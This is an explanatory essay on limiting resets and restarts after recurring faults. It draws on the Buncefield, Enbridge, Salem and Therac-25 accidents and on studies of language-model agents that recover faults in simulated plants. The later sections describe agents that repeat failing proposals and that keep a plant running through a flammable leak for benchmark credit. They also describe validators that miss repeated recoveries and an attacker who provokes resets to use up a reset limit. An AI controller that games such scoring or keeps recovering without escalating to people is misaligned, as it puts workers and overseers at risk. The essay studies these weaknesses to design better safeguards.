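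The new procedure removes an informal check. The old one didn't require an inspection of the fixture either, but it brought a technician to the line each time, and the technician might have noticed the same drive failing again.

Limiting the number of one-touch resets would keep most of their benefit. Suppose a misaligned fixture trips a drive 12 times a shift, and each reset takes three minutes. With unlimited resets, the line loses 36 minutes every shift. If the operator may reset the drive only twice, a technician handles the third trip, taking 17.5 minutes to restore the drive and another 15 to realign the fixture. The line then loses 38.5 minutes in the first shift and nothing from this fault afterwards. After an isolated emergency stop, the operator could still restart the line in three minutes.

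## Accidents in which a recurring fault was reset or restarted through

At the factory with the one-touch reset, an undiagnosed fault led only to lost production time. In four better-known cases, people reset or restarted equipment without finding the fault. The results were an explosion, a large oil spill, a nuclear reactor running without a working automatic shutdown, and fatal overdoses of radiation. Because people did most of the resetting, the cases show how repeated resets and restarts affect the evidence of a fault, but not how an AI controller would behave.

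### A sticking gauge at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, could hold 6 million litres of petrol. A gauge measured the level and raised up to three alarms as the tank filled. If the petrol rose past all three alarm levels, an independent switch was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

The gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August 2005, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and 11 December, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency). Supervisors sometimes freed it by "stowing", or raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, who never established the cause. Howard (2013) notes in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working when the contractor's engineer left but stuck again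 after each visit. Nobody seems to have considered fitting a new servo head.

Each reset brought back a believable reading and left little trace of the failure. The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially if stowing or a quick visit had removed the symptom. They recorded none of the 14 failures there, and the operations manager did not know how frequent the failures were. The depot had eight supervisors, so if they shared the failures equally, each dealt with at most two.

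At 03:05 on 11 December, the gauge stuck again while a pipeline was filling the tank. The reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The independent switch did not work either, because the contractor had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

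The depot had no limit on how often the gauge could stick before someone had to replace it or take the tank out of use. A limit of three resets in 24 hours would not have helped, because the failures came about a week apart on average. If the failures were evenly spaced, a limit of three in 30 days would have triggered an escalation in late September, more than ten weeks before the explosion. The count would have had to continue through the contractor's visits, because each visit seemed to fix the gauge and would otherwise have reset the count to zero.

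Whoever received an escalation would also have needed the power to stop deliveries to the tank. In April 2004, staff knew that the tank's previous independent switch was not working, but the depot kept using the tank until the switch was replaced in July. An escalation in September 2005 that only reported an unreliable gauge might not have stopped deliveries either.

Counting resets could not have helped on the night of the accident, because nobody knew that the gauge had stuck. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm if the level reading did not match the filling data. Such an alarm could have given the supervisors more than two hours to stop the delivery.

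Courts later convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The official investigation board recommended that fuel depots use high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. The Competent Authority concluded that managers should monitor the reliability of their safety-critical equipment. At Buncefield, that would have required a usable count of the gauge's failures.

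### Two restarts of a ruptured pipeline

Oil pipelines can raise leak alarms when nothing is leaking. If oil doesn't completely fill the pipe, a bubble of vapour can form, which operators call column separation. Leak detection software compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, and a bubble makes this comparison unreliable. Operators deal with column separation by pumping in more oil, but if the pipe has ruptured, this makes the spill worse.

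Enbridge's Line 6B ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, received a severe leak alarm within about five minutes, and an analyst attributed it to column separation. The alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing, and in that respect the leak resembled the feed pump's clogged strainer.

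The next shift started the line at 4:04 a.m. and ran it for 59 minutes. The leak alarms returned, and the pressure just downstream of the Marshall pumping station never rose above 3 pounds per square inch. By about 5 a.m., oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since 4:04. The operator told terminal staff that the line had either drained or was leaking.

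Staff restarted the line at 7:20 a.m. and ran it for another 32 minutes, with the same result. They had permission for a third start when a gas utility worker called at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. During the two starts, staff had pumped 683,436 gallons into the ruptured pipe, or 81% of the 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres) that escaped.

Enbridge already required operators to shut a line down if they could not restore the liquid column within ten minutes. The Tyee (2012) quotes the NTSB on the origin of this limit, a 1991 rupture in Minnesota that spilled 1.7 million gallons. During that rupture, staff in Edmonton attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping for more than an hour.

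In 2010, a draft procedure weakened the ten-minute rule. It let operators calculate how long the line would take to fill and wait ten minutes beyond that. The shift lead's estimate was 20 minutes, so even the draft would have ended the first start after half an hour. The rule also limited the length of each start but not the number of starts. At the average pumping rate over the 91 minutes, different limits would have had roughly these results:

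| Limit | Minutes of pumping | Gallons pumped into the ruptured line |
|---|---|---|
| No start after an unexplained leak alarm | 0 | 0 |
| One start of ten minutes | 10 | 75,000 |
| Two starts of ten minutes | 20 | 150,000 |
| What happened | 91 | 683,000 |

The other 160,000 gallons or so would have escaped under any of these limits.

The control centre escalated the problem, but the people it called had little new evidence. Before the second start, the shift lead telephoned an on-call supervisor, who said that the alarms meant either a leak or column separation. The analyst called the leak alarm "false" because column separation made the software unreliable. This assumed that the cause was column separation, which had not been established, but the supervisor advised trying again. Later that morning, another shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipeline.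 The manager thought it unnecessary, partly because nobody had telephoned Enbridge about a leak. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but those calls had not reached Enbridge.

Shift changes also left staff with less evidence of a leak. Enbridge did not require a written handover, and one of the shift leads on duty for both starts said that nobody had mentioned the first leak alarm, so they thought the alarms at 4 a.m. were the first.

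The staff had some reason to expect a harmless cause. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that Line 6B had three column separations in the previous 12 months, and quotes a pipeline safety expert, Kuprewicz, who said that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. If that figure applied here, and a start cleared a harmless column separation nine times out of ten, the probability of a leak would be 1% after the first alarm, 9% after one failed start and 50% after two.

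However, even a 1% chance of a leak was probably too high to justify starting the line. Enbridge put the cleanup cost at $767 million. If pumping into a leak added $300 million of that, and keeping the line shut for an inspection cost $1 million, the rule for comparing expected losses gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 300), or about 0.3%. On those figures, the first alarm would have justified sending someone to inspect the line.

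After the accident, Enbridge took action on operator training and the control centre, and replaced parts of Line 6B. Canada's regulator, the National Energy Board, did its own check of the Edmonton control room. It noted that staff had not followed approved procedures, so the accident was partly a failure to apply an existing limit.

### A failed shutdown at Salem

A pressurised water reactor like those at the Salem plant in New Jersey shuts down when its control rods drop into the core. Electric power holds the rods up, and opening either of two circuit breakers cuts that power. In 1983, each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic shutdown signal activated only one of them, the undervoltage device, while an operator's manual command activated both.

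On the evening of 22 February 1983, a power failure on one of the plant's electrical circuits cut the water supply to Unit 1's steam generators. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator who was already responding to the power failure shut the reactor down manually 3.6 seconds later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983) explained in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that the plant's staff believed the automatic system had worked.

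The manual shutdown hid the fault because it produced the result everyone expected from the automatic one. A computer printout had recorded both signals and the opening of the breakers, but the staff who reviewed it checked only the order of events. The plant's procedures did not require them to check the time between events. Managers believed they had dealt with the power failure and approved a restart on 23 February.

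Just after midnight on 25 February, the water level in a steam generator fell too low, and again neither breaker opened. This time about 25 seconds passed before operators shut the reactor down by hand, so the failure was obvious. Plant staff found the earlier failure on 26 February, when questions from NRC inspectors led them to look at the printout again.

Breakers had failed at Salem before:

| Date | Unit | What happened | Response |
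|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1982 | 2 | One breaker failed to open in a test | Staff replaced a coil |
| 6 January 1983 | 2 | One breaker opened 25 minutes late in a real shutdown | Staff serviced it, and later Unit 1's breakers |
| 20 February 1983 | 1 | Both breakers worked | None needed |
| 22 February 1983 | 1 | Both failed to open automatically | Staff restarted the reactor the next day |
| 25 February 1983 | 1 | Both failed to open automatically | The plant stayed shut down |

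*Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), by the NRC's executive director for operations, records the success on 20 February. That success shows why one good operation, or a count of consecutive failures, was a poor guide to the breakers' reliability. Dircks also reports that staff lubricated all but one of the failed devices soon after the second event, and that the failure then could not be reproduced. The lubrication had removed most of the evidence of what caused the failures, and the remaining device was damaged before investigators could inspect it. Wear, dirt and lack of lubrication were the likely causes, and the plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983.

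Neither event harmed anyone, because the reactor was at 20% power or less and the operators acted quickly. The NRC estimated that at full power, with a complete loss of feedwater and no automatic shutdown, the operators would have had about a minute and a half before the pressure could damage valves needed for emergency cooling.

For its planning, the NRC had been assuming that automatic shutdown fails about three times in 100,000 demands. With ten demands a year, each reactor would have one failure in about 3,300 years. A single failure was therefore strong evidence that the assumption did not hold at Salem, and a limit of two or three failures would have made little sense. But a limit of one would have worked only if the failure on 22 February had been detected before the restart. A computer check on the delay between the automatic signal and the opening of the breakers could have detected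 it.

### The review before restart

The NRC's July 1983 letter to all US nuclear plants, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, told them to describe how they would ensure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown, and the response of safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". An ATWS is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.

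NRC's *Issue 75* summarises the two parts of this review. The first is a procedure for analysing each unplanned shutdown and deciding when the reactor can safely restart. Under the NRC's guidelines for judging these procedures, the review team must determine the root cause and the sequence of events before anyone authorises a restart. The second is equipment that can record, recall and display enough data to diagnose the shutdown and show whether the safety equipment worked. Salem already had some of this data, but no procedure required anyone to use it properly.

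Requiring a review before restart means allowing no restarts without an explanation. A nuclear plant with around ten shutdowns a year can review each one. A plant with 100 pumps that each trip once every ten days would need ten reviews a day, and its engineers would soon be signing them without much thought. Such a plant could reserve the full review for trips in which a protective device failed or acted late, and simply limit the number of restarts after other trips.

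The NRC also required plants to test breakers after maintenance, keep the manufacturers' instructions up to date and connect the second opening device to the automatic signal. With that last change, a breaker opens even if its undervoltage device has failed. The failure could then go unnoticed, so the NRC required separate tests of the two devices. It also planned instructions for its regional offices on preserving evidence after an incident.

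The NRC proposed fining Salem's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, $850,000 and let the plant restart after repairs and changes to its procedures. One commissioner, Gilinsky, was not convinced that the underlying causes had been found and fixed.

### Five chances to continue on the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

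If the machine's software detected a minor problem, it paused the treatment. The operator could then press a single key, P for "proceed", to continue with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it suspended the treatment and required a full reset. For more serious problems, it suspended the treatment at once.

At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed four times, and each time the machine paused again. After the fifth pause, it suspended the treatment, and the clinic called a technician, who found nothing wrong. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

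The limit stopped the machine and led someone to inspect it, as intended, but it did not protect the patient. If the five attempts delivered equal doses, each gave at least 2,600 rads, or 13 times a typical treatment. Because a single restart could do so much harm, the limit should have been zero, though even that would not have prevented the first overdose.

The display also wrongly showed that the patient had received nothing. The operator continued for that reason, and another attempt would have been reasonable if the display had been right. The count could not correct the error because it recorded only the number of pauses, not what happened to the patient during them.

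Moreover, the limit applied separately to each treatment. Operators were used to frequent pauses that did no apparent harm, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. If those 40 faults had been spread evenly over 20 patients, each treatment would have had only two, and the machine would never have reached its limit. A daily count for the machine would have passed five during the third patient's treatment.

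After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection regulator asked AECL to make such faults suspend the treatment, with no option to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. In March 1986, a machine in Tyler, Texas, paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which could mean that the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator restarted the treatment with a single key press, which the limit of five allowed and a limit of three would also have allowed. The patient, who had already received one overdose, received another and later died.

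AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at Tyler, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Within days, it displayed the same message and gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found that they could produce the message at will by correcting the treatment settings very quickly, which the engineers had not done in their tests. To reproduce the fault, the engineers had needed to know the operator's exact actions before it, which neither the error code nor the number of pauses showed.

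The US Food and Drug Administration eventually got AECL to make several corrections. After these changes, a fault in the dose measurement suspended the treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings before restarting. AECL also added a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software, to protect against the first overdose, which no limit on restarts could have prevented.

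### Whether a count would have acted in time

The faults in these cases took from less than a minute to more than a week to come back. The table applies one of the earlier example limits, three restarts or resets in 24 hours, to each case.

| Case | Typical time between occurrences | Effect of three restarts in 24 hours | Rule that could have acted in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | About a week | None | Three resets in 30 days, then no more filling |
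| Enbridge | Hours | None, since it would have allowed a third start | No start until someone had inspected the line |
| Salem | Three days | None | No restart until the timing of the shutdown was explained |
| Therac-25 at Hamilton | Probably under a minute | One retry fewer | No retry, plus an independent beam shutoff |

An ordinary limit on the number of resets or restarts, counted over a long enough period, would clearly have changed the outcome only at Buncefield. In the other three cases, the restart itself could do serious harm or leave the plant without protection, so the limit should have been zero.

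Counting faults also requires someone or something to recognise them. Staff at Salem mistook the first failure for a success, and Enbridge's staff mistook a rupture for column separation. In both cases, existing measurements contradicted the harmless explanation. These were a 3.6-second delay at Salem and the difference between the oil pumped in and the oil delivered at Enbridge. A rule based directly on those measurements would not have depended on anyone's diagnosis.

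In two of the cases, staff escalated the problem, but the people they turned to did not identify it. Enbridge's supervisor judged the alarms from a telephone description, and the technician at Hamilton examined a machine that showed no fault at the time. Both would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as observations from a walk along the pipeline or a separate measurement of the dose.

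These cases are also a biased sample, because investigators rarely write long reports about restarts that work. Line 6B's three earlier column separations caused no known spill, and most of the Therac-25's pauses seemed harmless. The cases can't show how many unnecessary stops a stricter limit would have caused at the same sites, so they are better evidence for what should count toward a limit than for how high the limit should be.

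## AI agents that recover plant faults in simulation

People ordered most of the restarts in those accidents. Since 2025, groups at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have tested language models in a similar role in simulated plants. Their designs limit how many times a model may try to solve a fault, which is different from limiting how often the equipment may recover.

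### The propose, validate and retry loop

Suppose that deposits build up in a reactor's cooling jacket. The controller opens the cooling valve all the way, but the temperature keeps rising. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues describes how an AI agent would respond:

1. A program collects the plant's state, the detected fault and relevant facts from a knowledge graph, a database that links each piece of equipment to its function, limits and control logic. It puts all of this into a prompt.
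2. The language model proposes a recovery action, such as reducing the feed to the reactor.
3. A validator checks the proposal before anything reaches the plant.
4. If the validator accepts the proposal, the plant's ordinary controllers carry it out. If not, the program adds the reason to the prompt and the model tries again.
5. If the model uses up a fixed number of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over, for example a shutdown sequence.

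Three equations describe the loop. The first builds the prompt *p*:

*p* = Φ(*x*, *f*, *R*(*K*, *x*, *f*), *h*)

Here *x* is the plant's state, *f* is the fault, *R*(*K*, *x*, *f*) is what the program retrieves from the knowledge graph *K*, and *h* is the feedback from rejected attempts. Φ combines them into text. The model π then produces a proposal *a* from the set *A* of permitted actions:

*a* ~ π(· | *p*), with *a* in *A*

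The ~ sign indicates a random draw, since a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Finally, the validator *V* gives a verdict *z*:

*z* = *V*(*x*, *a*, *K*, *M*)

*M* is a model of the plant. It can be a list of permitted changes between operating modes, or a digital twin, which here means a simulation that starts from the plant's current state. Checking a list takes almost no time and catches mistakes such as naming a valve that does not exist, but it cannot detect that a temperature setpoint is out of reach when the cooling valve is already fully open. A digital twin can detect this but takes longer, which leaves time for fewer attempts.

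An earlier design by Vyas and Mercangöz at Imperial College had separate agents for operating the plant, validating actions and revising rejected ones. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a language-model controller performed about as well as a conventional one. Tests without the retry loop suggested that the loop was critical for handling nonlinear processes.

### What happens after the last attempt

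The published versions differ in what they do when the attempts run out. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system that shuts the plant down or calls for manual intervention. However, the pseudocode for its experiment sends the last rejected action to the plant as a "fallback". This was harmless in a simulation of a clogged pipe, but in a real plant, a bad action could get past the validator if the model repeated it until the attempts ran out.

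Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used a safer rule for a simulated reactor. If the model reached the limit of five retries, a fixed policy took over. They counted such runs as failures even if the plant kept operating, because they wanted to measure the model's own decisions. They also tested a small plant that mixes liquids from three tanks. Two small OpenAI models handled each fault ten times, with these numbers of successes:

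| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: main pump fails | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: main pump weakens | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: main line clogs | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: deposits in the cooling jacket | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: outlet pump weakens | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

Retries corrected only some mistakes. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed two retries and always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at the first attempt in four runs and failed in all six that needed a retry. With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini chose the right bypass route but often also switched on the weak pump. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with temporary errors but cannot make up for a model's failure to locate the fault.

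When the model succeeded in the jacket test, it did so by reducing the feed, which made the reactor produce less heat but left the deposits in place. This resembles cutting the feed pump's flow until the clogged strainer stops tripping it. The loop has no step for requesting a cleaning, and if someone later raised the feed, the fault would return as a new event with five new retries.

The monitoring software in this design also ignores expected disturbances after an accepted action, unless the plant crosses a hard safety limit. This prevents one fault from counting twice while the plant settles. But it could also hide a real recurrence, so the exemption should last only as long as the plant normally takes to settle.

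### Limiting attempts by category of failure

Vyas and colleagues recommend limiting retries by repeated category of failure instead of by raw count. They argue that this keeps the cost down without making the validator any less safe. They do not suggest a number, but an example shows how the rule could work. Suppose that two models face the stuck cooling valve:

| Attempt | First model | Second model |
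|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejected: cooling cannot reach the setpoint | Rejected: no such valve |
| 2 | Rejected: cooling cannot reach the setpoint | Rejected: feed setpoint out of range |
| 3 | Rejected: cooling cannot reach the setpoint | Rejected: level too high |
| 4 | Rejected: cooling cannot reach the setpoint | Accepted |

A limit of three attempts would stop both models after the third. A rule that stops a model after its second failure in the same category would end the first model's attempts sooner and let the second model find a solution.

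The first model's behaviour is realistic. GPT-4o-mini used up its retries on the stuck valve with proposals that kept failing the same recovery test. Outside industrial plants, Kadu and Krishnan's *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* describes agents that commit to a wrong approach early and repeat minor variations of it until they run out of steps.

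Stopping at the second failure may be too strict, though. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed two retries to solve the stuck valve. If both rejections were for the same reason, the rule would have turned ten successes into fallbacks. Stopping at the third failure would have avoided this.

A category limit also needs an overall limit. With *c* categories and a rule that stops at the *k*th failure in any one of them, a model can make up to

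*c* × (*k* − 1) + 1

failed attempts. For six categories and a limit of three, that is 13, which could take longer than the plant can wait. As with restart counts, the categories should not depend on the model's own descriptions, so they should come from the validator.

### The OperAItor test plant

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *OperAItor*. They built a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. It has a reactor, a ten-tray distillation column, eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of duty and standby pumps. Six of its 11 protective interlocks stop the plant. The process is hypothetical, since real plants run this reaction in the gas phase at much higher temperatures.

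The monitoring software tracks 34 measurements and the outputs of all eight controllers, so it can detect a fault that a control loop is compensating for. A language model then receives a diagnosis and proposes a plan of up to three commands. The model can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a spare pump, use auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can also request a reset of an interlock that has not stopped the plant, once the reading is back in range. It cannot change trip settings or bypass an interlock.

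The model can submit at most four plans per decision. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking them:

| Validation | What it checks | If no plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only whether the plant can carry out the commands | No special rule |
| Language-model judge | A second call to the same model reviews the plan | No new command |
| Digital twin | A 30-minute simulation of the plan | The best plan that improves on doing nothing, if there is one |
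| Admissibility rules | Evidence, hazard, authority and procedure | No new command |
| Rules and simulation | The same rules, then a 30-minute simulation | No new command |

The set-ups therefore usually fall back on leaving the plant as it is, with its ordinary controls and interlocks still working, and none of them calls a person.

In a separate test of the checks, an agent deliberately submitted inadmissible proposals in 20 cases, and the rules blocked only 12 of them. When the monitoring software first confirmed a problem, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios. A plant that counted recoveries by the model's diagnosis would, at a similar error rate, assign about a quarter of them to the wrong cause.

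### Plant stops with and without agents

The 20 scenarios consist of ten single faults and ten combinations of two or three. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Vyas and Mercangöz then ran every combination of model, validation and scenario once. GPT-5 nano took part in two versions of the experiment, one with repeated decisions and one with decisions triggered by events:

| Validation | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano, event-driven | Qwen3 8B, event-driven | Mistral 7B, event-driven | Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven |
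|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Admissibility rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

In the repeated version, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the software detected the fault. The plant stopped in 5 to 11 scenarios, depending on the validation. In the event-driven version, the agent made one decision per fault and could make another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. With the three stronger models, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios.

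Without validation, GPT-5 nano had nine stops when it could intervene every five minutes and seven when it could not. The two versions also used different diagnosis methods and gave the model different feedback on rejected plans, so any of the three changes could explain the difference. With the digital twin, the number of stops instead rose from five to seven, so the results do not show that fewer interventions are safer.

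The results come from single runs, which adds to the uncertainty. If only two scenarios had a different outcome, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, both would change the same way half the time by chance. The drop from 13 stops to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, is better evidence. By the same calculation, the probability of a change this large in either direction by chance is at least about 3%. However, this is the largest of 20 such comparisons, which weakens the evidence.

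When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without validation, but with the admissibility rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Blocking bad actions therefore doesn't fully explain its improvement. The rules require the model to submit a structured record of its evidence and the procedure it followed, and filling in that record may have guided it towards a useful command. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the checks themselves.

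### Repeated adjustments to a hydrogen vent

One scenario shows what repeated recovery can do even if no single action looks dangerous. Ten minutes into the run, the valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor begins to lose capacity, and ten minutes later it can open only to 20%. With no agent and the fault left in place, the plant stops at about 178 minutes.

Without validation, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut the feed rate and changed the pressure setpoint. The benchmark removed the fault at about 188 minutes, but these adjustments had upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum that collects liquid from the top of the column ran low, and the plant stopped at about 237 minutes. The plant stopped at about 246 minutes with the language-model judge and kept running with the digital twin.

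The attempt budget, which allowed up to four plans per decision, did nothing to prevent these stops. In a separate test, the monitoring software confirmed this kind of fault after eight and a half minutes. If it detected the fault continuously from then on, the agent could make more than 30 decisions before the fault went away, and submit over 120 plans without exceeding the budget.

A limit of three recovery actions would have blocked the fourth adjustment about 15 minutes after the first. If the first three hadn't made matters much worse, a person would have had roughly two hours to deal with the valve.

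The length of the scenario also affected the result. It ended at about 248 minutes, and the judge's run failed two minutes before the end. If the scenario had been 15 minutes shorter, both runs would have counted as successes.

### Faults that an agent cannot fix

In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. They tested this with an offline program that simulated the available actions and chose the one with the largest safety margin, or escalated if none was safe enough. It escalated in all four scenarios. The program did not test combinations of actions, which might still work.

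The agents in the main experiment had no command for escalating to a person. They could either do nothing or propose something that would not work. Without intervention, the plant stops 9 to 13 minutes after the first of these faults begins, so a person would need to hear about it almost immediately. An agent that used all its attempts first could take up much of the time available for an orderly shutdown.

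More information did not reliably improve the agents' choices. For six scenarios that had gone badly, Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini an operating manual, descriptions of the process and extra details about the control loops. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid back to the column from a drum that was already draining. A limit on repeated failures would be useful here because it does not require the model to detect its mistake.

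### Why an attempt budget is not a restart limit

Suppose a loose wire trips one of the plant's pumps every six hours. Each time, the agent proposes a restart, and the validator accepts this first plan, so the agent uses only one of its four attempts. The next trip counts as a new decision, and the agent gets four attempts again. After 30 days, it has restarted the pump 120 times without using more than one attempt per decision.

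The equations for the loop show why. The feedback *h* contains only rejected attempts, so a successful recovery adds nothing to it. The validator's inputs are the present state, the proposed action, the knowledge graph and the plant model. Neither the tutorial nor *OperAItor* describes a count of earlier recoveries. A plant could add the recovery record *r* as another input:

*z* = *V*(*x*, *a*, *K*, *M*, *r*)

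The validator would then check the record and reject a restart if the pump had reached its limit. Adding the count to the prompt could help the model diagnose the fault, but would not force it to stop proposing restarts. The tutorial already recommends logging every proposal, verdict and outcome, so much of the necessary data would exist.

The digital twin would not solve the problem, because it simulates only 30 minutes ahead. A plan counts as a full recovery if the plant returns to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes and no new serious alarm or violation occurs in that half hour. The feed pump with the clogged strainer ran for 34 minutes after its third restart, so that restart would have passed even if the twin had reproduced the strainer perfectly.

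### Faults that disappear on schedule

The benchmark also repairs every fault itself. It first simulates each scenario without an agent to determine when the plant would stop. In the runs with agents, it removes the fault ten minutes after that time, or later if a second fault starts late. If the plant would not have stopped, it removes the fault after 30 minutes. Every agent gets the same schedule, which makes the comparison fair, but an agent can succeed by keeping the plant running until the fault disappears.

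Keeping a real plant running through a fault may be the wrong aim. In one scenario, the drum at the top of the column leaks 100 kilomoles an hour, which at the drum's normal composition is nearly 6 tonnes an hour of highly flammable liquid, mostly acetone. GPT-5 nano without validation worsened the leak's effects by lowering the drum's level setpoint, and the plant stopped at 23 minutes instead of 46. With the digital twin, the agent kept the plant running until the benchmark sealed the leak at about 56 minutes, by which time about 4.5 tonnes would have escaped. The run counts as a success, but an operator would have good reason to shut the plant down at once.

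After the last fault disappears, a simulated operator tries to reset any remaining interlocks every five minutes. The interlocks still have to meet their normal reset conditions, but the operator does not inspect anything, and there is no stated limit on the number of tries. This is reasonable in a simulation where the fault has definitely gone, but in a plant the same routine would reset interlocks without checking whether the fault was still there.

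### How the score treats repeated recovery

Vyas and Mercangöz give each run a score in dollars:

score = operating margin + change in the value of stored liquid − $20,000 if the plant stops

The margin includes sales, raw materials and heating. At the benchmark's prices, the plant earns about $800 an hour before heating costs, so one stop costs more than a day's earnings. Without agents, the plant falls $399,000 short of fault-free operation, and stops account for $360,000 of that. The best set-up recovered $265,000 of the total shortfall, mostly by avoiding stops.

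The score includes no separate charge for a restart, a switch to a spare or a change of setpoint, so an agent that recovers a pump 120 times loses points only if those recoveries reduce production or use more energy. If each restart caused $200 of wear, 120 of them would cost $24,000, more than the charge for a stop. The score also favours running through the leak over stopping, because the 4.5 tonnes of acetone that escaped are worth less than $6,000, even at the selling price.

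The simulated clock also pauses while the agent computes a decision. Mistral 7B with the digital twin averaged 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision on the researchers' computer. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later. With a running clock, an average decision would have left about nine seconds to detect the fault and bring the spare pump up to speed. GPT-5 nano with the admissibility rules took 28 seconds, so it would have had a realistic chance of preventing the stop.

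Vyas and Mercangöz have published the simulator, the agents and the records of every run, so other researchers could test recurring faults on the same simulated plant. For example, they could make a pump trip every six simulated hours until the agent asks for a repair. They could measure how many times the agent restarts the pump before asking, and how often it asks for repairs to a healthy pump after a few harmless trips.

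### Rebooting a process after an intrusion

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) describe an agent that can reboot industrial processes in response to cyberattacks rather than plant faults. They built it at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and trained it with reinforcement learning. It does not use a language model. Existing security guidelines leave most intrusion responses to people.

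The test network has three supervisory computers and two controllers, each running a water tank. An attacker already has access to the connected office network and tries to tamper with the tanks through a supervisory computer. The agent cannot see how far the attack has progressed. Every 30 seconds, it receives six counts of network traffic and chooses whether to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything. A reset reboots the component and changes its login details and network address, which removes the attacker's access but can briefly interrupt the process.

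The agent learned to minimise a total penalty. In each 30-second step, a tampered tank adds 10 points and a computer adds up to 3.5, depending on how far the attacker has got. Resetting a computer adds 2 points and resetting a tank process adds 3. A simple rule that looked only one step ahead would therefore reset a tank process if the probability of tampering was above 3 / 10, or 30%, so it could often reset a healthy process.

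Le and Stadler trained the agent in a simulation based on 14 days of traffic from a software replica of the network, then tested it on the replica. Against three types of attacker, their best version performed almost as well as one that could see everything the attacker did. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that this version relies on a model of the attacker's behavior, which may not match how a real intruder behaves.

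The agent loses 3 points for each reset, no matter how many it has already made, and Le and Stadler describe neither a limit on resets nor a handover to a person. None of the agent's actions removes the attacker from the office network. After a reset, the attacker can find the computer again, break in and return to the tanks in as few as five steps, or two and a half minutes. A 50-minute test would leave time for up to 20 such attempts.

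An attacker could exploit a fixed limit on resets by provoking resets until the agent had none left and then tampering with a tank. When the agent reached the limit, the plant would need to disconnect the supervisory computers from the tank controllers and let the controllers run on their own, if the process can operate safely that way. It would also need to call someone who could remove the attacker from the office network. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work and plan to include safety constraints in tests with an industrial partner.

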